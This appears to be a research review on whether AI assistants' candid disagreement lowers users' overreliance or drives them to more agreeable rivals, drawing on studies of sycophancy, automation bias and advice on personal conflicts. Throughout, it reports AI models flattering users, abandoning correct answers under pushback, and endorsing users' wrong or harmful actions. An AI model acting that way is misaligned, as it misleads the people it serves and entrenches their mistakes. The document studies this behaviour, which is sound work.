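# Does an AI assistant's candid disagreement reduce overreliance, or send users to more agreeable rivals?

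## What it means for an assistant to disagree, and for users to over-rely or leave

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions, edit text and give advice in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, which its developer trains on a large body of text and then on judgements of its replies. People bring these assistants opinions, plans and drafts as well as factual questions, and some of what they bring is wrong. An assistant that points this out may protect users from their own mistakes and from its own, but it may also irritate them enough that they go elsewhere.

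Suppose a man plans to leave his job and put $60,000 of savings into a subscription service for fresh dog food. He will sell each box for $30, ingredients and packaging will cost $19, and the courier will charge $14. He pastes the plan into an assistant and says he thinks it is ready to launch. An agreeable assistant praises the idea, calls the numbers promising and offers to write the announcement. A candid assistant tells him that he will lose $3 on every box, that more customers will increase the loss, and that he should solve the courier problem before he resigns.

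The candid reply is an example of *candid disagreement*, in which the assistant says, with reasons, that the user's claim, plan or work is wrong or weak, and maintains this unless the user gives it a good reason to change. If the man answers that he just feels sure, the $3 loss remains and the assistant should stand by its objection. If he produces a courier's written offer of $8 a box, each box now earns $3, and the assistant should say that too. The agreeable reply is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user more than the facts or merits warrant.

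Most people use the *default assistant*, a model with no instructions to be more or less agreeable. This default is not neutral. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on a benchmark in which users state an opinion. The model agreed with the user 71.7% of the time by default and 54.8% of the time when instructed to put accuracy before agreement.

### Four acts under one name

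Candour can take several forms, and researchers have often studied them together.

An assistant can contradict the view a user opens with, such as that a plan is ready. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for failures to do this by adding a hesitant wrong guess to factual questions. The guess lowered the accuracy of one model from that period by up to 27%.

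An assistant can hold its ground when the user pushes back. Sharma and colleagues had models answer questions, then told them the answer seemed wrong and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Recent models do better, though not reliably. Under repeated challenges in Naveed and Fain's test, the default GPT-5.4-mini was right 59.6% of the time, and the accuracy-first version 81.9%. But holding firm only helps when the first answer was right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the right answers that models abandon after a challenge and the wrong ones they correct. It reports that even an uninformative challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if it has room to reason before it answers.

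An assistant can also volunteer counterarguments, even when the user has made no claim to contradict. For example, it might raise the courier cost when the man asks only for help naming the company. The "challenging" assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) worked partly this way, under instructions to question users' views and argue against them. An omitted counterargument is harder to notice than a false statement, and researchers have studied such omissions less. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found 44 that covered open capitulation on checkable claims and 16 that covered subtler deference on matters of opinion, such as leaving out the other side.

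Finally, an assistant can criticise the user's work. When Sharma and colleagues asked for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, the comments on the same text were warmer if the user claimed to have written it or to like it. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can either praise a user or agree with them without doing the other. For example, it might admire the user's prose while rejecting their arithmetic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) shows that researchers can adjust praise and agreement separately inside a model.

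Lumping these acts together makes research results hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues compare two benchmarks and report that Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model on the one built on factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on the one built on social advice. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the experts differed widely over which behaviours count; the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Experiments on users have the same problem. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant had instructions to judge claims on their merits, point out flaws and hold its position. Participants rated it as less respectful and less satisfying than the default, but the ratings don't show which of these three behaviours they disliked.

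### Rudeness, and disagreement for its own sake

How bluntly an assistant speaks is separate from whether its verdict is negative. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem that the assistant would otherwise judge to be bad. The assistant can give the same negative verdict by saying that it sees the appeal but finds important flaws, or by saying that the poem is bad and the user is wrong to like it. A curt "I like the poem" would be sycophantic without being warm.

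Isley and colleagues call the considerate manner *receptiveness*: showing that you have taken in the other person's view while keeping your own. They had a model rewrite comments in which users of a Reddit forum told people they had behaved badly. The rewrites were 1.5 standard deviations more receptive, and 97.9% of them kept the original verdict, yet they scored as more sycophantic on common measures of "social sycophancy". So a developer who reports a lower score on such a measure may have made the model more honest or only colder.

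An assistant that disagrees for its own sake fails in a different way. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which a simulated user tentatively offered the correct answer to 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. Models that had received ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy accepted the correction only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. In the dog-food case, such an assistant would reject the $8 courier offer. Models trained instead to reason about their own uncertainty accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of the corrections, so a developer can make an assistant firm without making it stubborn.

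### Overreliance, underreliance and dependence

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting its advice when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that both are behaviors rather than feelings. Someone can distrust an assistant and still copy its answer to save time. One cause of overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

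To measure reliance, experimenters usually ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and then ask again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It yields combinations such as these:

| User's first answer | AI's advice | User's final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance: the AI has confirmed a mistake |
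| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance: the AI has talked the user out of a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate: the user has resisted bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance: the user has ignored a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate: the user has accepted a correction |

Sycophancy mostly does its harm in the top row, where the man believes in his plan, the assistant echoes him and he goes ahead. Several popular measures miss this. The *switch fraction*, for instance, is the share of cases in which people change their answer to match the AI's, so it doesn't count his case as reliance, because he never changed his answer. A newer scheme in Raees and Papangelis's review excludes the row because it covers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree.

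Candour should reduce the cases in the top row, because the assistant stops echoing users' mistakes. It can also add cases to the row below, because an assistant that argues confidently for a wrong answer may talk a user out of a correct belief that a flattering assistant would have left alone. Whether candour lowers overreliance on balance therefore depends partly on how often the assistant is right when it disagrees. That can be hard to establish outside factual questions. Ibrahim and colleagues note that advice about relationships or careers often has no agreed correct answer, and influence in a long conversation has no single moment at which to measure it.

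*Dependence* means turning to an assistant often, or in place of one's own thinking or other people, whether or not its advice is right. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance and overdependence as separate patterns that can feed each other but can also arise alone. One change could push them in opposite directions. Say a woman asks an agreeable assistant 20 questions a week. It is wrong on four, and she accepts three of the wrong answers, or 75%. A candid version teaches her to question what she reads, but it also impresses her, so she now asks 100 questions a week. She gets 20 wrong answers and accepts five, or 25%. Her rate of overreliance has fallen by two-thirds, but her dependence has grown fivefold and she acts on more bad advice. The figures are invented, and the case shows what the definitions allow, not what an experiment has found.

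### How a displeased user can leave

The man with the dog-food plan has several ways to avoid hearing about his courier again.

He can go to another provider. *Switching* here means moving some or all of one's use from one provider's assistant to another's. Companies have made this easier. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced tools for moving memories and chat history from other AI apps into Gemini. Claude also has an import feature, which Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* explains.

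A user who wants a kinder response can stay with the product and choose a friendlier setting. In December 2025, about a month after adding styles that included one named Candid, OpenAI let ChatGPT users turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. A warmer tone need not change the assistant's verdict on a business plan, but such a user will probably try these settings first.

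Or he can keep using the assistant for recipes and spreadsheets but stop asking it about the business. A provider would have trouble spotting this, because he still uses the assistant every day. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and found that people's reasons for keeping AI out of a task vary with the task. They most often cited distrust for companionship and worry about data for personal advice, while many preferred to do creative work themselves.

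People who turn to another assistant often keep using the first, though how often depends on what is counted. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different ones for different tasks. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used two or more within six months, but they recruited largely through technology forums. The data firm Apptopia measured app use on phones instead of surveying people. Its *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) counted only apps that a person opened at least five times in a month, and found that 86% of American users used a single chatbot app, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. Many people seem to have a second assistant available but seldom open it. That makes switching easy for someone who is annoyed, but these figures don't show that annoyance causes people to switch.

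Apptopia found that after ChatGPT users downloaded Claude, their time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5% over the next 30 days. In the other three pairings it studied, people spent more time with their old app after trying a new one. These figures don't isolate disagreement as a cause. Awan and colleagues asked about nine possible reasons for adopting an assistant, including price, speed, answer quality and content policy, but not how agreeable it is.

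### How user approval becomes model behaviour

Companies also respond to displeased users who stay, because users' reactions help to shape the next model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the process for ChatGPT, and Sharma and colleagues describe the part that turns human choices into a score. In outline:

1. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *preference model*, which gives any reply a score $r$. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so a reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.
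2. Developers combine scores of this kind with other signals, such as correctness, safety and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and give each a weight. The result is the *reward*.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, and the training process makes high-reward replies more likely and low-reward ones less so.
4. The company runs the new model through evaluations and has its staff try it. Then comes an *A/B test*, in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the company compares their ratings, choices and patterns of use.
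5. If the results look good, the company releases the model to everyone.

Approval enters this process through the comparisons, the clicks and the A/B test. If agreeable replies win slightly more often, as Sharma and colleagues found in one set of preference data, training pushes the model toward flattery, even if no one at the company wants that. Accuracy also wins approval, which partly counters this, but in April 2025 the push toward flattery produced a version of GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. An A/B test is also poorly suited to detecting overreliance, because it records that the man gave the launch announcement a thumbs-up and came back the next morning, but ends long before his losses are clear.

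### Measuring both effects

Candour can both reduce overreliance and drive users away, because these are separate outcomes. A user may drop his plan because the assistant disagreed with it, then cancel his subscription.

Experimenters would test whether candour reduces overreliance by assigning people at random to a candid or an agreeable assistant, including some advice they know to be wrong, and comparing how often each group accepts the wrong advice. They would also have to count how often people accept right advice, or an assistant that people ignore would look like a success. Many experimenters test whether candour reduces use by asking about *return intention*, a participant's stated wish to use the same assistant again. A company can observe the *return rate*, the share of real users who come back within a day or a week. Neither measure shows where people go if they leave. To find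 out, researchers would need to vary candour at random and follow the same people across rival products.

Users who leave for a rival still make decisions with its advice, so they count towards whether candour reduces overreliance overall. Suppose, hypothetically, that users of an agreeable assistant act on wrong advice in 10 of every 100 decisions, that a candid version cuts this to 6, and that the figure at a more flattering rival is 12. If a share $x$ of users moves to the rival, the overall figure is $6(1-x)+12x$, which stays below 10 as long as fewer than two-thirds leave. This calculation holds only if the people who leave are typical. If they are the ones most swayed by flattery, the candid assistant keeps the users who needed candour least, and a much smaller share leaving could cancel the gain.

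## Decision aids that make people think before accepting advice

Researchers were studying how people use advice from autopilots, alarms and diagnostic software long before AI assistants could hold a conversation. Although flattery was not a factor with these systems, the studies are relevant to candour because they show how readily people accept a machine's advice and how hard it is to make them check it first.

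### Automation bias in the cockpit and the clinic

Automation bias was first noticed in aviation. Planes still crashed after autopilots were introduced, which *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, attributes partly to complacent crews and imperfect automated guidance. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, distinguished two kinds of mistake. In a *commission error*, people follow a machine's wrong instruction. In an *omission error*, they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If an assistant helps the man with the dog-food plan name his company but never mentions the courier, it makes an omission error more likely.

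*Check the box!* reports that some remedies for automation bias worked in flight simulators. People showed less bias when they were responsible for the overall result, and they performed better after experimenters explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Working as a crew did not help.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* later measured how much a medical aid can help or harm. Software that warns of dangerous prescriptions cut errors by 58.8% when it was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than when they had no software.

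Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

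### Making people answer first

One response to overreliance is to make the aid a little harder to use. A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they think before accepting advice, as a checklist does in a hospital. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these functions with AI advice.

In the experiment, 199 online participants saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing an ingredient that had little.

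Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its advice at once, with an explanation and, in one version, a note when it was unsure. The rest faced one of three obstacles: a button they had to click to see the advice, a 30-second wait, or a requirement to answer alone before seeing the advice and revising. The last is closest to candid disagreement, because people learn that the AI disagrees with an answer they have already given.

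When the AI recommended the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time. Designs that made people think before accepting the advice cut this to 48% and raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%. That is a large fall in overreliance, but people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right.

The obstacles also did not improve decisions overall. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without one. They did better with an obstacle when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right. The obstacles seem to have made people more sceptical in general, and only partly better at telling good advice from bad.

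Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I would like to use this system frequently" averaged 3.78 for immediate advice and 3.62 for the obstacles, while trust averaged 3.91 and 3.72. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people did find the obstacles more complex. The claimed trade-off is based mainly on correlations. Where participants trusted and liked the system less, they did better on the questions it got wrong. Some of that would happen with any design, since people who distrust an AI are less likely to accept its wrong advice.

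The trade-off is clearer among the half of participants with a high *need for cognition*, who enjoy effortful thinking. In this half, the obstacles cut the following of wrong advice from 77% to 57%, and the wish to use the system frequently fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Both changes were significant. In the other half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant, and the ratings barely changed. The group that benefited most clearly also lost the most interest in using the system, which should worry a company that wants to both protect and keep its users, though the experiment measured only whether people intended to return. Being delayed also annoys people in a different way from being told by a chatbot that they are wrong, and ratings of such a chatbot depend partly on its manner.

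### Questions and explanations

Later experiments suggest that what people think about matters more than how much an interface slows them down. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI that set out a plan before showing its draft. One group had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

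The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Adding the what-if questions brought no further benefit. Yet users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose between the two versions by asking users would have picked the one that reduced overreliance less.

Such questions are a gentler alternative to disagreement. An assistant could ask the man what his plan assumes about delivery costs and let him discover the $3 loss himself, but this would only work if he did the calculation.

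Explanations have a less encouraging record. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), people accepted wrong advice more often when it came with written reasons, although in principle reasons help people catch bad advice by giving them something to check. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. The trained tutors went along with wrong advice 66% of the time when it was only a label and 75% of the time when it included reasons. For the online participants, the rate rose from 76% to 80%.

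The written reasons also made people less likely to reject correct advice, so accuracy did not change significantly. But people took about 75% longer on each item. This matters for candour because giving reasons can make an objection more persuasive even when it is wrong.

Whether reasons reduce overreliance may depend on how easily people can check them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the advice easier than solving the problem alone. It also describes experiments by Kim and colleagues in which clickable sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, depending on the wording. By this standard the courier objection is good, because the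 man can subtract $19 and $14 from $30 himself. A warning that "the market is saturated" would give him much less to check.

### Panels that agree and disagree

Someone who doubts an assistant can ask another. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how users respond when AIs agree or disagree with one another. In the main experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each prediction, they gave an answer, read the verdicts and reasons of one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, while participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

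When a participant's first answer differed from the view of most of the panel, the chance of switching to the majority depended heavily on whether the panel was unanimous:

| Task | Three AIs, all agree | Three AIs, 2–1 | Five AIs, all agree | Five AIs, 4–1 | Five AIs, 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

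A single dissenter in a panel of three cut switching by nearly half in every task. This reduced overreliance on wrong advice. On the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong majority 60% of the time when the panel was split, compared with 21% when it was unanimous. But people whose first answer was wrong also became less likely to accept a correction from a right majority. They accepted it 46% of the time when the panel was split, compared with 90% when it was unanimous. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

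The reason is probably that each question had only two possible answers. If a participant disagreed with the majority, any AI that dissented agreed with the participant. This supported participants whether they were right or wrong, so less conformity did not reliably produce better decisions. On the income task, when participants initially disagreed with a panel of three, their final answers were right 57% of the time after a unanimous verdict and 51% after a split one. With panels of five, people were still more accurate after a 4–1 split than they had been on their own, but a 3–2 split brought no significant gain in any task.

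Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomize whether the AIs agreed. AIs tend to split on harder cases, so participants may have been right to give a divided panel less weight. The study did randomize the panel's size, which had modest effects. Accuracy was higher with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but not significantly higher on the reoffending task. Five AIs gave no significant improvement over one in any task.

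### When an AI confirms a mistake

A trivia tournament gives a more dramatic example of AI teammates misleading people. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recruited 23 experienced quiz players, who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, the human players first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and decided on a final answer.

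The teams used this advice well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When they were right and an AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer only 1.7% of the time, and when they were wrong and an AI was right, they failed to adopt its answer 3.9% of the time. But if one AI had confirmed their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time.

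The agents' task in this experiment was to win points, not to flatter, and an agent that repeated a team's mistake had presumably made the same mistake itself. Questions that fool both people and machines are also likely to have an especially tempting wrong answer, which would keep some teams from switching even without an agent's confirmation. Still, the gap between 3.9% and 64.5% is very large, and it fits the panel results. A sycophantic assistant would supply this kind of confirmation whenever its user was wrong. If the man asks two assistants about his plan and one praises it, the praise may cancel the other's warning.

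The players also had trouble telling which AI to believe. Gor and colleagues coded the teams' discussions and found that when players relied on the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful and helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

### Correcting people without teaching them

If confirmation entrenches people's mistakes, contradiction should help to correct them. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this with 67 people over four weeks. At each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds. The chatbot confirmed correct judgments. When a participant was wrong, it acknowledged their reasoning,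 presented evidence from a web search and argued for the right answer. Afterwards, participants judged new items without help.

People who began a conversation with the chatbot holding a wrong view changed it 81% of the time, and those who began with a right view kept it 99% of the time. Accuracy on the discussed items rose by an average of 21 percentage points.

However, people did not learn to spot fakes by themselves. In week 4, before using the chatbot that day, participants were 6.8 points less accurate than in week 0, though this fall was not statistically significant. On the new items they judged after talking to the chatbot, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the decline came from fake items.

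It is safer to conclude that repeated correction built no lasting skill than that the chatbot eroded participants' judgement. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, and tired or bored participants might have shown the same decline. Some participants thought otherwise. Of the 67, 18 began as sceptics and grew more confident in the AI over the month, and at least one came to credit it with teaching them to identify true information.

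When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be less accurate during the conversation but more accurate on new items afterwards. This is one of many exploratory correlations that Rani and colleagues examined, but it makes sense because a user who has to work out the answer gets more practice than one who receives it. A company might find such a chatbot hard to sell, because its benefit would appear only after the user stopped using it.

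The researchers had also made sure that the chatbot would be right by testing it on 55 news items and dropping the six it misclassified. The study therefore shows how well an assistant can correct users when it is right, but not how many users would have accepted the chatbot's advice when it was wrong.

### When the objection is wrong

Suppose a user faces 100 two-choice questions. Alone, the user gets 60 right. The assistant gets 80 right, and its errors are independent of the user's. On average, both are right on 48 questions, only the user is right on 12, only the assistant is right on 32, and both are wrong on 8.

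An assistant that only echoes the user leaves the user with 60 right answers, however accurate its own answers would be. A candid assistant objects on the 44 questions where its answer differs from the user's. Suppose it persuades the user on 70% of the 32 questions where only the assistant is right, and on 40% of the 12 where only the user is right. The user then gains 22.4 right answers and loses 4.8, for a total of 77.6.

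Now suppose the assistant is right only half the time. The user and the assistant are both right on 30 questions, only the user is right on 30, and only the assistant is right on 20. If the user can still tell good objections from bad ones as well as before, candour helps slightly, with 62 right answers compared with 60 from an assistant that echoes the user. A user who cannot tell them apart, and gives way 55% of the time, ends up with 54.5 right answers on average.

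| Assistant | Both right from the start | User right and stands firm | User wrong and accepts correction | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoes the user | – | – | – | 60 |
| Candid, right 80% of the time | 48 | 7.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 |
| Candid, right 50% of the time, user discriminates | 30 | 18 | 14 | 62 |
| Candid, right 50% of the time, user does not | 30 | 13.5 | 11 | 54.5 |

In general, let $u$ be the user's accuracy and $a$ the assistant's. Let $p$ be the chance that the user gives way to a right objection and $q$ the chance that the user gives way to a wrong one. Compared with an echo, candour changes the share of right answers by

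$$(1-u)\,a\,p \;-\; u\,(1-a)\,q.$$

The first term represents the user's errors that the assistant corrects, and the second represents the right answers it talks the user out of. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, the expression becomes $p(a-u)$. A user who cannot tell right objections from wrong ones therefore benefits from candour only if the assistant is more accurate than they are.

The hypothetical user who gives way to 70% of right objections and 40% of wrong ones may be better at telling them apart than real people are. Tsuchiya and Baba measured these rates for people who got advice from a single AI. On the income task, people gave way to right advice 59% of the time and to wrong advice 51%. On the reoffending task, the rates were 36% and 27%. On the dating task, they were 42% and 44%, so people were no more likely to give way to right advice than to wrong advice.

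With these rates, the assistant that is right 80% of the time still raises the user's score from 60 to between 68 and 73. The one that is right half the time lowers it to between 55 and 59 on all three tasks. Users might learn to distrust the weaker assistant, which would reduce the loss. But real assistants probably tend to fail on questions that people also find hard, so a good assistant would have fewer user errors to correct than the example assumes.

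So the same candid assistant can correct users' errors but also lead them to rely too much on its wrong objections, because its accuracy varies with the question. It will almost never be wrong that $30 is less than $33. If it tells the man that his neighbours won't pay $30 for dog food, he may know better, and he would do well to ask them before accepting the objection.

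## The Science experiments on advice about personal conflicts

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with known answers, but a quarrel with a friend rarely has one, and an assistant that hears only the user's side can easily take it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports how often AI models do this and describes three experiments on people who receive such advice. It concludes that agreeable advice makes people less willing to mend their disputes, but that they still like it.

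### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, three sets of text. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had also answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where users describe a conflict and ask whether they are at fault. The forum had blamed the writer of each post. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

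The best-known result, that AI "affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. The wording sounds like a ratio, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as one. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that figure. The differences average 48, so the models endorsed users about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. If the 49% were a ratio, the models would have endorsed users only about 58% of the time. On the Reddit posts, models sided with the writer 51% of the time and the human figure was zero, so a ratio can't be calculated.

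The 87% covers only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which for the median model meant 885 of the 3,027. The human figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts on which the forum had sided against the writer.

Models endorsed the user an average of 47% of the time on the harmful statements, which had no human comparison. The rate ranged from 22% to 71% across models, so a user who disliked one model's objections could have found a more agreeable model. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

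Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng argued that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond to someone they know (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single baseline is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute because users often expect that kind of neutrality from AI. Paid online raters gave similar results. They said it is an open question whether a user's friends would be closer to the models or further from them.

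### Three experiments with 2,405 people

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one, a husband tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Forum users had blamed the writer in all four cases, while GPT-4o had not. Each participant read either an agreeable reply saying they were not in the wrong or a critical reply saying they were. They then wrote a message to the other person and answered questions about the dispute and the adviser.

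The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and chatty and others machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI had generated every reply.

The third experiment came closer to ordinary use because its 800 participants each discussed a real dispute from their own past with a chatbot, for eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had instructions to be polite. One had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and wrong.

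The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after agreeable advice than after critical advice. Trust is scored from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the live chat.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
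| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Return intention | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the live chat, agreeable advice made people feel about 25% more in the right, about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and 13% more inclined to use the AI again. The effects on judgement were about twice as large in the imagined disputes, probably because people accept a verdict more readily when the quarrel isn't theirs and they have read only a paragraph about it. Every difference was statistically significant.

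Willingness to repair is an average of three intentions: to apologise, to do something to make things better, and to change something about oneself. The messages participants wrote are a little closer to behaviour, though nobody sent them. In an exploratory analysis, about 75% of those who got critical advice apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50% of those who got agreeable advice.

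A friendlier tone did not change how much the advice swayed people's judgement. People trusted the reply more and rated it more highly when they thought a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

Tone may matter more for whether people want to come back. In the first experiment, agreement raised people's intention to return by 0.83 points when replies were machine-like, but by only about 0.26 points when they were warm. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, so it is only weak evidence that people mind criticism less when it is friendly.

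### The other person's side

Cheng and colleagues suggest that agreeable replies affect users partly by leaving out the other person in the dispute. The agreeable chatbot mentioned that person less often than the critical one, and it rarely invited the user to consider their perspective. Earlier research had found that people who focus on themselves are less inclined to make amends. A user who spends eight rounds of conversation on their own good intentions may not think about the friend they hurt.

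This is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. A chatbot can hardly tell users they have wronged someone without mentioning that person, so the critical chatbot would have talked more about the other person whether or not doing so affected users. The verdict alone might explain the results. Researchers could separate the two by testing one chatbot that describes the other person's view but sides with the user, and another that blames the user without describing that view.

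A later experiment by some of the same researchers gives a reason for doubt. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes a study of 1,099 people in which one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot.

### Whether people notice

Stanford University (2026), where Cheng works, reported that participants called the two kinds of chatbot objective equally often, which it said suggested that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. This may be partly because the models seldom said outright that the user was right. When one user asked about having misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

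However, the evidence that people can't tell when a chatbot is flattering them is thin. It comes from comments that participants wrote after their conversations, in which 7% of those who had used the agreeable chatbot and 8% of those who had used the critical one described it as objective or unbiased. Most participants did not raise the subject, and the researchers did not ask whether the chatbot was flattering them.

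People can notice flattery when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), participants read conversations between a chatbot and another user, then rated whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions, flattered excessively or seemed eager to please. Chatbots instructed to flatter scored higher for sycophancy than those instructed to challenge. But flattery of a stranger is probably easier to spot than flattery of oneself. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study may also have noticed that the chatbot agreed with them, but considered it objective because they believed they were right.

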